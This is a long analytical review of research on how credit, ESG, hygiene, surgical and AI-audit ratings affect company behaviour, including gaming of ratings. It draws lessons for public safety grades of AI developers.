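The assets a company sells may be better evidence of its motive than the reason its managers give. Large companies report separately on their main lines of business, called segments. Bongaerts and Schlingemann matched each of 1,610 asset sales to the segment it came from. They matched more than half by hand, using deal descriptions and annual filings.

The researchers first compared the segments with similar businesses at other companies. They found no sign that downgrades made companies more likely to sell segments that lagged behind their industry peers on any of five performance measures, including profitability and cash flow. If downgrades imposed discipline, companies should have become more likely to sell those segments.

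After an upgrade, companies were 15 percentage points less likely to sell a segment with below-average profitability. The researchers interpret this as a sign that managers face less discipline once their company's rating improves. If so, ratings do affect discipline, but this effect is undesirable.

They then compared each segment with the rest of the same company, which produced their main evidence for financial constraints.

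- Downgraded companies were about ten percentage points more likely to sell a segment with low cash flow.
- They were also about ten points more likely to sell the segment with the best growth prospects, as judged by the ratio of market value to book value in its industry.
- They were not significantly more likely to sell non-core segments, those outside the company's main industry.

A company short of cash has good reasons to sell its most promising business. Such a business often needs heavy investment before it pays anything back, it offers lenders little collateral, and buyers want it. A company trying to correct its mistakes would normally keep such a business, unless the market had overvalued it.

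The growth result is the best evidence for the financial motive, but it is fragile. It holds only for the segment with the highest prospects in each company. When Bongaerts and Schlingemann looked at all segments with above-median prospects, the effect was no longer significant. They explain that segments within a company often differ little on this measure.

The cash-flow result is harder to interpret than the study suggests. After an upgrade, companies were 17 percentage points more likely to sell a segment with low cash flow, a bigger increase than after a downgrade. An upgrade doesn't leave a company short of money, so companies must at least sometimes sell these segments for other reasons. Companies on negative watch were 12 points less likely to sell them, although a watch should also strain their finances.

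The study's failure to find an effect for non-core segments isn't conclusive either. The estimate was an increase of two points, with a margin of error from about −7 to +11, so an effect as large as the ones for cash flow and growth could have gone undetected.

One result points towards discipline. Downgraded companies were seven points more likely to sell segments with low asset turnover, meaning few sales relative to the assets used. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, but it rose to eight points and became significant at the 5% level once Bongaerts and Schlingemann accounted for watchlists. They point out that a segment with low turnover may also tie up cash in unpaid invoices, so a company might sell it for financial reasons. That is reasonable, and it means this test can't separate the two motives.

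### Earlier versions and other responses

The conclusion about motive changed while the study was in progress. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, an undated abstract on an Erasmus University Rotterdam website, appears to describe an early version. It reports that downgraded companies were more likely to sell their poor performers, and that shareholders gained more from sales that followed a downgrade. The abstract presents this as evidence of discipline and finds only limited support for financial distress as the motive. A conference paper by Bongaerts and Schlingemann with the same title already used the sellers' stated purposes as a test.

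By March 2020, Bongaerts and Schlingemann had adopted the financial explanation. *The real effects of rating actions* (Bongaerts and Schlingemann, 2020) gave the same main estimates as the later working paper: 45% for downgrades, 39% for watchlists and 156% for sales with a financial purpose. It also tested whether downgrades have the most effect on companies whose assets are easy for others to use, as they should if companies that badly need cash care more about keeping the cost of selling low. The effect of a downgrade was about four times as large in the tenth of companies with the most reusable assets as in the tenth with the least. The researchers later dropped this test, and by 2022 ease of reuse remained in the analysis only as a control.

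Every version of the study found more asset sales after downgrades, but the conclusion about motive reversed. Researchers often change their conclusions for good reasons, such as better data or a referee's objection, and the later version examines rival explanations much more thoroughly. Still, the finding about motive evidently depends more on how researchers run the tests than the finding about sales does.

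All the versions mainly examine one kind of response, asset sales. Bongaerts and Schlingemann caution that their results may not apply to companies whose assets are hard to sell, which must raise cash in other ways. Discipline could also take the form of cost-cutting or layoffs. They consider this unlikely because, in their view, their results show that managers are strongly attached to the businesses they run. But that inference is only as reliable as the tests that failed to find discipline in asset sales. Many useful corrections also involve no transaction, so a database of corporate deals would not record them. For example, an AI developer could give its head of safety the power to stop a release.

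## Other studies of what companies do after a credit downgrade

Other economists have studied how companies change their investment, borrowing, public forecasts and accounts after a downgrade, in addition to asset sales. Some of them used downgrades that were unrelated to how managers ran the company. Most of the results fit the financial constraints channel. A few researchers interpret their results as discipline, but they usually mean that companies became safer for lenders, not that badly run companies were corrected.

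### When a government drags its companies down

Rating agencies seldom rate a company above the government of its home country, a practice known as the sovereign ceiling. When an agency downgrades a government, it tends to downgrade companies at the ceiling too, while companies rated slightly lower can keep their ratings. The Greek company Titan Cement had a rating at or above Greece's when S&P downgraded the country in 2011 and again in 2015.

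*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (2017), by Heitor Almeida and three other economists, uses the sovereign ceiling as a natural experiment. Its treated companies were rated at or above their government just before the government was downgraded. *Exogenous Credit Rating Changes and the Provision of Voluntary Disclosure*, by Basu, Naughton and Wang (2018), reports that such companies had a 59% chance of being downgraded within the month, compared with 9% for companies rated one notch lower.

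Companies at the ceiling are more creditworthy than the companies they are compared with, so a national slump should hurt them less. If they cut back more, the most likely reason is their rating.

One objection is that the ceiling has a rationale, since a government in default may block payments abroad, which can make even a sound company a worse risk for foreign lenders. *Sovereign Risk Ceilings* (2026), from CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University, cites Moody's data on emerging markets showing that over three-quarters of rated companies and local public bodies did not default during four-year windows around sovereign crises. These figures support the design but don't prove it, because a company that survived a crisis may still have been riskier during it. The ceiling is still in use. A shorter CCSI paper from May 2026 describes a government's rating as an effective upper limit on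 domestic borrowers' ratings.

Almeida and his colleagues matched each treated company with one below the ceiling in the same country and year. The two companies in each pair were also similar in size, debt, cash, investment, foreign sales and dependence on the government. The table shows what happened in the year of the government's downgrade. The comparison figure for borrowing comes from a digest by the CFA Institute (2017), a professional body for investment analysts.

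| | Companies at the ceiling | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, as a share of capital | Fell from 26.6% to 17.7% | Fell by 2.6 points |
| Net new debt, as a share of assets | Fell from 7.5% to 2.4% | Fell by 2.3 points |

The unadjusted gap in investment is 6.4 points. After the economists correct for remaining differences between the pairs, it grows to 8.9 points, a third of what the companies had been investing. The companies' bond yields also rose more than those of lower-rated companies, by 0.34 percentage points within three months and 0.61 within six. The evidence that the companies borrowed less and issued more shares is statistically weaker.

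These results rest on 73 treated cases, which Basu and colleagues count as company-years, so one company can appear more than once. The investment estimate is also suspiciously large. Many companies at the ceiling kept their rating. If companies at the ceiling were about 50 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and the whole effect came through those downgrades, each downgraded company would have cut its investment by about 18 points, or two-thirds. Lenders may have penalised the companies that kept their rating because they expected a downgrade, or chance may have inflated the result. Most of the government downgrades also came during financial crises, when a company that lost one source of money would have struggled to find another.

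Downgrades caused by the ceiling provide little evidence about whether criticism disciplines managers. A company downgraded because of its government hasn't been criticized, so its managers have no fault to correct. The experiment measures how much a downgrade can change a company by raising its borrowing costs.

Agencies also change ratings when they revise their own rules. In November 2013 S&P updated its criteria, which raised the ratings of 44 American companies and lowered those of six. *Managing for Ratings* (Alanis, Payne and Picard, 2020) compared 31 of the upgraded companies with similar ones and found that the upgraded companies borrowed more relative to the shares they issued, paid lower yields, invested more and bought back more of their own shares. When Moody's changed how it treats preferred stock, a hybrid of debt and shares, some companies borrowed and invested more although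 "nothing really had happened to the companies" financially, according to a researcher quoted in *Credit Ratings Can Shape Corporate Financial Decisions* (McCombs School of Business). *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings* (Kisgen, 2018) found that changes in Moody's adjustments to reported debt affect borrowing and investment most among companies near the investment-grade line. Companies seem to borrow and spend as much as their ratings allow, whether or not their finances have improved.

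### Companies with money to fall back on

If downgrades affect companies by making money scarce, they should have less effect on companies with a reliable source of funding. Bedendo and Siming (2018), in *The Mitigating Effect of Bank Financing on Shareholder Value and Firm Policies*, tested this on American companies from 2001 to 2013. They expected banks to be more willing than bondholders to keep supporting a troubled borrower, because banks know their borrowers better.

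Their results for high-yield companies (those rated below investment grade) fit that idea. Share prices fell by 3.4% on average in the three days around a downgrade. The fall was about 0.18 percentage points smaller for every additional ten percentage points of a company's debt that came from banks. A one-standard-deviation increase in the bank share, about 30 percentage points, was also associated with 8% more capital spending in the following year and a 17% smaller reduction in leverage (the share of a company's financing that is debt).

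Bank debt made no significant difference for investment-grade companies, perhaps because they have so little of it. The top-rated ones get about 5% of their debt from banks. Bank debt also made no difference to asset sales in either group, although Bedendo and Siming measured these only by changes in total assets.

Companies don't choose their lenders at random, and a bank may lend most to the companies it already expects to recover. Bedendo and Siming reduced this problem by comparing companies with similar ratings and finances, but they couldn't account for what only the bank knew. Still, Agha and Faff (2014) found much the same with a different measure in *An investigation of the asymmetric link between credit re-ratings and corporate financial decisions*. Among companies with financial flexibility, meaning ready access to cash or new funding, a downgrade led to no change in the cost of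 capital, capital spending or the mix of new debt and shares.

This would be odd if downgrades worked mainly by disciplining managers, because a manager's faults need correcting whether or not the company can still borrow. The result suggests that even a rating with financial consequences would put little pressure on an AI developer that has plenty of cash.

### What companies disclose

Basu and colleagues also used the sovereign ceiling, but they looked at whether managers publish earnings forecasts, which are usually voluntary. In the year of a government downgrade, companies at the ceiling became 18.2 percentage points more likely to issue one. Other companies showed no measurable change. The study has only 35 cases of a company at the ceiling in a downgrade year, across nine countries, so the increase amounts to about six more cases with a forecast.

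The researchers also tested the effect of higher ratings, using a larger sample of 346 companies. Rating agencies had been overstating the pension debts of some American companies until a new accounting rule removed the item that caused the error. The companies that this helped most gained about a quarter of a notch in their ratings relative to the others, and became 15.7% less likely to issue forecasts. In both tests, the price of insurance against default moved no differently for the affected companies, which suggests that their real credit quality hadn't changed.

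Two other studies found a similar pattern. Wang and Xie (2021), in *Credit Ratings and Corporate Information Production*, report that companies at the ceiling produced more information after their government was downgraded, especially if they relied heavily on outside finance. They also report that the extra information affected the companies' later access to the bond market. Gillette, Samuels and Zhou (2020), in *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*, found that higher ratings led American local governments to disclose less, except where federal funding brought direct enforcement.

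Guanming He found in *Credit Ratings and Managerial Voluntary Disclosures* that companies close to a rating change revealed more about their product and expansion plans, without favoring good news or hiding bad news. This suggests that more disclosure after a downgrade isn't necessarily self-serving.

If an AI developer reacted to its safety grades as these companies did, it would publish more after a poor grade and less after a better one. Publishing more could be enough to raise its next FLI score.

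The comparison may not carry over to AI safety ratings, though. *The Regulatory Role of Credit Ratings and Voluntary Disclosure* (Basu, Naughton and Wang, 2022), the published version of the study, attributes the effect to the use of ratings in regulation, whereas the 2018 version emphasised the agencies' role as suppliers of information. The effects that Almeida and his colleagues found also seemed stronger when a downgrade mattered more for the capital that banks must hold, which hints at the same explanation. If regulation is the reason, a rating that no regulator uses would not have the same effect on disclosure.

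### Write-downs after a downgrade

*Do firms manage earnings after a downgrade in their credit rating?* (Koerniadi, 2023) found that downgraded companies made accounting choices that lowered their reported income. Those that fell below investment grade also reported larger impairments, which are reductions in the stated value of assets. Managers have some discretion over both.

The charitable explanation is that managers had been overvaluing the company's assets and stopped after the downgrade, because an embarrassing loss is easier to admit once everyone knows the company is in trouble. In that case the downgrade would have led to more accurate valuations, which is arguably a form of discipline.

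Koerniadi favours a less flattering explanation, known in accounting as a "big bath". Managers who expect a bad year anyway record as many losses as they can that year, so that later years look better. Suppose a company values a factory at 100 in its accounts and expects to use it for ten more years. It deducts 10 from its profits each year for wear. If it writes the factory down to 70, it takes a loss of 30 at once but then deducts only 7 a year, so its annual profit rises by 3 even though the factory produces no more than before.

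The accounts look identical in the year of the write-down whether the factory was worth 70 or 100. An outsider would have to wait to see whether the written-down assets kept earning as much as before. The sovereign ceiling can also help tell the two cases apart, and *Taking a Big Bath upon a Sovereign Downgrade* applies it to companies' accounting choices. A government's downgrade gives no news about one company's factories, so extra write-downs by companies at the ceiling are hard to defend as honest. Koerniadi notes that earlier research found income-decreasing choices after government downgrades, which makes the big bath somewhat more likely.

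An AI developer could similarly lower its baseline by counting every minor event as a safety incident in the year of a bad grade. If it later returned to a narrower definition, its incident record would improve without any change in safety.

### Managing the ratio

Rating agencies closely watch a few financial ratios, such as debt divided by operating earnings. A company that needs a better ratio can repay debt or spend less on research, because research costs reduce earnings. Suppose a company owes 310 and earns 100, and the agency wants a ratio of no more than 3. The company can repay 10 of debt, or it can cut its research budget by 3.4, which raises earnings to 103.4 and brings the ratio just under 3.

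*Real costs of corporate credit ratings* (Begley, 2015) found that companies near an important threshold were more likely than similar companies to cut spending on research and overheads before they issued bonds. Their innovation, profitability and market value relative to assets were then more likely to fall. According to CPA Practice Advisor, an accounting publication, they were about 25% more likely to see citations to their patents drop for several years.

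Begley sees this as a drawback of making rating criteria transparent. FLI publishes its indicators, so a developer that wanted to improve its rating quickly could likewise take money from safety work that no indicator covers.

*The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025), the newest large study of thresholds, is more favourable to the agencies. Since the 2008 financial crisis, S&P has increasingly told companies what levels of their financial ratios would lead to a downgrade. The share of its reports that include such thresholds rose from 9% in 2007 to 70% in 2012. The study extracted thresholds from over 20,000 reports, and its final sample covers 1,331 American companies from 2008 to 2020.

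More companies were just within an S&P threshold than just past it. Companies closer to breaching one issued less debt over the following year and improved their sales growth and operating margins, and these effects were strongest among high-yield companies. Huang and colleagues describe the thresholds as a way for agencies to discipline companies, although S&P can't enforce them. About 32% of breaches led to a downgrade or a more negative outlook within a year, compared with 18% for companies in general.

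This fits the theory of the credit watch, in which most of a rating's effect comes before any downgrade. The evidence is weaker than that from the ceiling experiments, however, because S&P chooses the thresholds, and it may set a demanding one when it knows that a company already plans to reduce its debt. Regression to the mean is also a problem. Huang and colleagues measure how tight a threshold is by the gap between it and the company's current ratio, so a company that has just had an unusually bad year will seem to face a tight one, and its ratio will probably improve the next year anyway. When they repeated the analysis with made-up thresholds, based on averages for the company's industry and rating, they found a much smaller relationship, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the whole result.

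A company with better ratios also isn't necessarily better run. Some of the improvement in margins could come from the research cuts that Begley found, though those cuts explain the faster sales growth less easily.

### Investment cuts as discipline

*Do Credit Ratings Affect Firm Investments?* (Bannier, Hirsch and Wiemann, 2012) makes the most direct case that ratings discipline companies. It starts from Boot and Milbourn's model, in which companies are tempted to gamble with lenders' money, which sets their owners against their bondholders. Bank loan contracts often restrict a company's investments but bonds rarely do, so a rating agency might monitor the company for bondholders.

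Bannier and colleagues found that companies cut investment around negative rating events and raised it around positive ones. The response was strongest where the conflict was most severe. They report that changes in performance, investment opportunities or the cost of capital don't explain it. The response was weaker when rating agencies competed more with one another, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weaker monitoring.

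The link with conflicts of interest is some evidence for a discipline theory, which predicts such a link. But financial pressure could also explain it, because the companies most tempted to gamble with lenders' money are those deep in debt, which also find it hardest to raise cash. Financial pressure could explain the result on competition too. If competition makes ratings less reliable, investors will pay less attention to them, and a downgrade will put less financial pressure on the company.

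Much of the disagreement with Bongaerts and Schlingemann comes from different definitions of a fault. Bannier and colleagues looked for excessive risk, which hurts lenders, while Bongaerts and Schlingemann looked for businesses that managers keep for their own satisfaction at shareholders' expense. A downgrade could easily reduce the first problem without affecting the second. Blomkvist (2021), in *The Initial and Subsequent Credit Rating Effects of Acquisitions*, found that once companies had obtained a rating and made their first acquisition, they bought less, and what they bought was less volatile and more likely to take them into new lines of business. Blomkvist calls this self-discipline, since a more varied company is a safer borrower, but Bongaerts and Schlingemann would treat some of those new lines as non-core business that discipline ought to remove.

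The outcome a study measures also matters, because a fall in total investment, unlike an asset sale, doesn't show what the company gave up. The companies Begley studied cut spending and did worse afterwards, so a researcher who saw only the cuts could have mistaken them for restraint.

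## Environmental, ESG and consumer ratings

Ratings of how companies treat the environment and the public resemble AI safety grades more closely than credit ratings do. The rater usually chooses which companies to rate and judges their conduct, and it has no direct influence on their borrowing costs. Many of these are environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, where "social" covers the treatment of workers and communities.

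KLD Research & Analytics, a pioneer of such ratings in the United States, worked much as FLI does. Its analysts read regulatory filings, company reports and the press, and spoke to managers. As Sharkey and Bromley describe, they also used their own judgement, for example in deciding how serious a lawsuit was. Unlike researchers on AI, those who study KLD's environmental ratings can see what a company did after a poor rating without relying on the rater's next opinion, because American law requires many factories to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release.

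### Poor ratings and toxic emissions

In 2001 KLD extended its ratings to every company in the Russell 1000, an index of the thousand largest listed American companies. In 2003 it added the next 2,000. Companies didn't choose to be rated, and their pollution had no bearing on when KLD first rated them, so the expansion is a rough natural experiment.

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) followed several hundred companies, some of them newly rated by KLD. A company counted as poorly rated if KLD listed at least one environmental "concern", such as hazardous waste or trouble with regulators, and no "strengths". Newly rated companies with poor ratings then reduced their toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies did. Emissions are a physical quantity that the rater doesn't control, so this is some of the best evidence that an unsolicited rating can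 change what a company does.

The response was stronger among companies that had cheap improvements available, as a company probably does if it pollutes more per dollar of sales than most of its industry. Some fixes that companies report to the government are very cheap. A computer and electronics firm reduced its lead emissions by replacing a plating bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals firm had shift supervisors check for leaks every four hours. The response was also stronger in heavily regulated industries, such as mining, oil refining, paper and chemicals. A poor rating may worry managers more there because an inspector could act on the same facts.

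Sharkey and Bromley later used the same expansion to study 252 companies from 2000 to 2004. They estimated that emissions were about 83% lower at poorly rated companies than at unrated ones, after adjusting for size, sales and the general downward trend. That figure is too large to take literally. The researchers used the logarithm of each company's emissions plus one pound. On that scale, halving emissions from 10,000 pounds is a drop of about 0.7, while cutting them from 10,000 pounds to zero is a drop of 9.2. A few companies that stopped emitting altogether can therefore produce a very large average reduction.

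The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. However, in the same analysis, companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings had emissions about 92% below those of unrated companies, and the difference between that and the 83% for poorly rated companies is well within sampling error. So this sample supports Chatterji and Toffel's finding that poorly rated companies improved relative to unrated ones, but not their finding that these companies improved more than those with better ratings.

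If shame or regression to the mean were the main cause, the poorly rated companies should have improved most. Perhaps managers paid more attention to pollution once KLD rated their companies, whatever the rating. Part of the fall in emissions may also have had nothing to do with ratings. KLD added companies in two large batches, in 2001 and 2003, and Sharkey and Bromley couldn't fully separate the effect of a rating from whatever else happened in those years. They assumed a steady trend in emissions over the period, although 2001 was a recession year.

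### When a company's rivals have ratings too

Sharkey and Bromley were more interested in whether a company pollutes less when KLD rates more of its rivals. They identified rivals by comparing the product descriptions that companies file with the US securities regulator. On average, KLD had rated 26% of a company's rivals, and each additional percentage point was associated with 6.6% lower emissions the following year.

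Companies varied widely around this average. The table shows how a company's emissions changed as KLD rated more of its rivals, broken down by the company's own rating and industry.

| Company's own rating | Less regulated | More regulated | Less competitive | More competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear change | Fell | No clear change | Fell |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Fell | Fell | Fell | Fell |
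| None | No clear change | Fell | No clear change | No clear change |

Poorly rated companies, the ones a rater would most like to influence, responded to having rated rivals only where regulators or competitors were also putting pressure on them. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that ratings complement regulation and competition rather than replace them. Unrated companies in heavily regulated industries also reduced their emissions, so ratings may affect some companies beyond those rated.

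The row for poor ratings is the most interesting and the least reliable. Only about 70 of the study's 854 yearly observations come after a poor rating, and each comparison splits these in two. The model for competitive industries also implies, absurdly, that a poor rating raised a company's emissions about 2,000-fold if KLD had rated an average share of its rivals. Sharkey and Bromley acknowledge the increase in a footnote, without giving its size, and suggest that such companies may have put their market position ahead of the environment. More likely, the model estimates too much from too few companies.

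Companies report their own emissions, so they could also have lied. Lying is riskier where inspections are frequent, so if false reports explained the results, the reductions should be smaller in those places, but they weren't. This test is crude, though. It classifies each company by the state of its headquarters, although its factories may be elsewhere, and it uses inspection rates from 2009, several years after the emissions.

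Sharkey and Bromley also argue that if companies had been gaming KLD, their ratings would have improved while their emissions stayed the same. Instead, between 2001 and 2004, emissions among rated companies fell, and the share with good ratings fell from 11.5% to 4.7%. But KLD added many smaller companies in 2003, so the 2004 figures describe a different group, which weakens this evidence.

AI developers compete fiercely, which suggests ratings would influence them more, but they face far fewer rules than oil refiners do, which suggests a weaker influence. The effect on unrated companies appeared only under heavy regulation, which is less encouraging for a rater that hopes to influence smaller developers it doesn't cover.

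### A good rating followed by less giving

KLD also rated companies on philanthropy. In the early 1990s it classed a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profits to charity, and one of its founders hoped this would lead other companies to give more. Lewis and Carlos studied the ratings' effects and summarised their findings in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies below the threshold didn't respond. Those rated generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of above 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

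The outcome measured is the money companies gave, so the change is in conduct and not just in a score. Lewis and Carlos argue against regression to the mean, the obvious rival explanation, on the grounds that the gap in giving between the two groups had lasted for many years before KLD published anything.

Lewis and Carlos suspect that favourable ratings embarrassed managers. Most investors at the time thought that a company should maximise value for its shareholders, so a reputation for generosity suggested that managers were giving away shareholders' money. They also found that financial analysts and large investors penalised companies with favourable ratings, though only slowly.

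Average giving fell to about 1.5%, the level KLD required, so a simpler explanation may be that some companies learned from the rating that they were giving more than they needed to. A company that wanted to keep the label cheaply would have aimed just above 1.5%, and one that wanted to lose it would have aimed below. An average near the threshold fits either motive, or a mixture of the two.

The lesson for AI safety depends on which explanation is right. If managers feared their investors, a high safety grade could do harm at a developer whose investors consider safety work a waste of money. If they were economising, any rater that publishes a clear threshold for a good grade could cause the same harm, whatever investors think.

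### What companies do after an ESG downgrade

The KLD studies mostly compare rated companies with unrated ones. *The economic impact of ESG ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) examined downgrades, using ratings from MSCI, a large provider of financial indexes and data. It found that companies adjusted their governance practices after a downgrade, but showed no comparable response on environmental or social matters.

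*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023), a detailed draft from the previous year, covers 3,665 listed American companies and 2,133 downgrades between February 2013 and September 2020. MSCI grades companies from CCC to AAA relative to others in their industry. A company can be downgraded because its rivals improved, because MSCI thinks it faces more risk, or because MSCI changed the weight of an issue. To get closer to what companies did, the researchers used MSCI's separate scores, from 0 to 10, for how well a company manages each issue, and followed them for two years.

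| Part of the rating | Average score just after a downgrade | What happened over the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 3.35 | No significant change |
| Social | 3.29 | Fell from about six months on, continuing an earlier decline |
| Governance | 5.22 | Rose, after falling in the year before the downgrade |

The draft speculates that governance reforms cost less and cause less controversy than environmental or social ones. For example, a company can change its board members much faster than it can replace a furnace. The guess would fit Chatterji and Toffel's finding about cheap improvements.

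But the outcome is MSCI's opinion of the company, and the governance scores help determine the rating. The researchers acknowledge that a causal interpretation may therefore not be warranted, although they later cite the reversal of the decline as support for one. Regression to the mean could also produce that reversal, and would explain why governance scores slipped after upgrades. The environmental and social scores showed no similar rebound, which suggests that regression to the mean isn't the whole explanation, unless governance scores are noisier. MSCI also measures part of governance relative to other companies, so a company's score can rise because others got worse.

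Investors did react to the downgrades. Funds with an explicit ESG objective held 13.1% less of a downgraded company's shares two years later, and shareholders earned about 2.4% less than expected over one year. The funds cut their holdings slowly, and the size of the drop in the underlying score made no clear difference. These patterns suggest, according to the draft, that managers were mainly complying with rules that require them to hold highly rated companies. Pension funds that can buy only highly rated bonds face a similar restriction, but the scale here is tiny because ESG funds owned less than 0.2% of the total assets in the sample. Of five major ESG ratings, only MSCI's had a detectable effect on the funds' holdings. A second or third rater may therefore add little pressure if investors follow only one.

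Downgraded companies also didn't change their capital spending. The effects of an ESG downgrade are small compared with the large cuts in investment after credit downgrades caused by the sovereign ceiling.

Negative press coverage may change companies' behavior more than a bad rating does. Gantchev, Giannetti and Li found that companies improved their environmental and social practices after negative coverage, with a large improvement in environmental practices. Their sample was international and their data came from other sources, so their result isn't directly comparable with the one on ratings. Still, managers can learn what went wrong from a news story about a spill, but may not be able to from a downgrade from BBB to BB.

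A change in rating method offers a cleaner test, as it did with Moody's. In 2020 Refinitiv, another ESG rater, revised how it calculates its scores, and many companies' scores rose or fell although their conduct had not changed. According to *Do Firms Care about ESG Ratings* (2024), the companies whose scores the revision lowered most improved them more in the following years, in all three parts of the rating. Companies whose scores the revision raised showed no similar improvement.

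This is good evidence that companies care about their scores, and it doesn't depend on a company having had a bad year. But because the outcome measured is the score itself, it is poor evidence that companies behave better. Companies that were marked down also had more room for their scores to rise.

Some of the pressure may come from lenders. In *Do Debt Investors Care about ESG Ratings?*, Steffen reports initial results from work with Fabisik and Schaefer on what happened when another ESG rater changed its method. Interest spreads on the loans of downgraded companies rose by about 12.5%, which would raise a spread of 4 percentage points to 4.5. These spreads come from investors' trading in existing loans, so a downgraded company would pay more mainly when it next borrowed.

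### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant hygiene grades reach their audience much more directly than ESG ratings, because customers see them at the door. Los Angeles County introduced the best-known scheme in 1998. Inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100, and the county converted the scores into letter grades on a card in the window, with an A for 90 or more.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after Los Angeles restaurants began posting hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. The higher scores could have come from lenient inspectors, who may be reluctant to give a restaurant 89 when 90 earns an A. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which neither restaurants nor inspectors control. They estimated, by comparing Los Angeles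 with the rest of California, that the cards had reduced these admissions by 20%. Their study became a standard example of a public grade that prevents harm.

Later research did not support the health result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more hospital data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the cards appeared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county normally has 100 admissions for foodborne illness a year but has 125 in an outbreak year. When the outbreak ends, admissions fall by 20% even if no kitchen is cleaner. A comparison with the rest of the state could then wrongly credit the cards with the fall.

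Ho and his colleagues then tested the explanation by applying the original method to other counties in Southern California, which had not changed how they graded restaurants. They found the same "effect" there, which the cards in Los Angeles are unlikely to have caused. The cards may still have prevented some illness, but the hospital data no longer show it. The remaining evidence is mainly that scores improved.

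Scores can also rise until they no longer separate good performers from bad ones. In an earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho examined restaurant inspections in ten places and found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a good score was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be at a later inspection. Disputes over grades also took inspectors' time away from more dangerous restaurants. A company under pressure from a grade can push back at the rater, which may be cheaper than fixing the problem.

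### Surgery report cards and the choice of patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients by hospital and surgeon. These report cards measured real harm rather than paperwork, but a surgeon could lower the death rate either by operating better or by operating on healthier people.

The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were. This helps only if the records include what the surgeon knows. The following example uses invented numbers.

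A surgeon has 80 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 20 very sick ones. The records suggest a 6% risk for the sick patients, but the surgeon can see that it is really 12%.

- If the surgeon operates on everyone, the records predict 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8 deaths, and 1.6 + 2.4 = 4.0 occur on average. The surgeon looks 43% worse than expected.
- If the surgeon turns the sick patients away, the records predict 1.6 deaths and 1.6 occur. The surgeon now looks exactly as good as expected.

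The surgeon's skill is the same in both cases. If a fifth of the rejected patients die without the operation, total deaths rise from 4.0 to 5.6, but the extra deaths don't appear on the report card.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this in the records of elderly patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states before and after the report cards were introduced. They followed heart-attack patients in general, including those who never had surgery, so a hospital couldn't improve the result by turning someone away.

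They found that providers did select patients. Surgery shifted towards healthier people, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. The report cards also led to a better match between patients and hospitals, but on balance patients' health got worse and treatment cost more, at least in the short run. The result could partly reflect other changes in the two states, and hospitals may have adapted later. Still, this study measured harm more directly than any other here.

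AI developers have a similar choice when they decide which models to give to outside testers, and how early. A developer could hold back a model it expects to do badly, or release it only to business customers whose problems seldom reach the press. A researcher who counted failures only in the tested models would miss these cases, just as someone who counted deaths only among surgical patients would miss deaths among patients who never had surgery.

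## Repeated audits and transparency scores of AI companies

Besides the safety raters, two groups of researchers have scored AI companies by name, published the results and later scored them again. One group tested the companies' products on a set of photographs and found them more accurate the second time. The other measured how much the companies disclosed about their models. The companies disclosed more the second time, but the disclosures often described practices that hadn't changed, and companies withheld some of the same facts about their next models.

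### Facial analysis before and after an audit

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The test photographs showed members of parliament from African and European countries. All three products made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

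*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018. All three companies from the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it. The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows how often each product misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate in the first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
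|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. IBM's new version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

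In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did about as badly as the named companies had in that audit. Image recognition was improving quickly at the time, but if the named companies had improved only for that reason, Amazon and Kairos should have had error rates similar to theirs. Both could have read *Gender Shades* and tested their own products, so a published warning about the problem apparently wasn't enough. That suggests the named companies were protecting their reputations as well as learning from the audit.

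Regression to the mean isn't a likely explanation either. The researchers used the same photographs in both audits, so an unusually difficult set would have affected both results.

The comparison has a gap because the first audit has no figures for Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% at the time, it would have improved by about 19 points without being named, roughly as much as Microsoft did. The comparison group also has only two companies. The named companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they may have improved less on other kinds.

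Even so, the outcome was the number of mistakes a product made, which no company could lower by publishing a policy. The fault was also narrow and easy to measure, and engineers could probably correct much of it by training on a wider range of faces. Most of FLI's indicators concern policies, governance and disclosure, which outsiders can't test by counting a product's mistakes.

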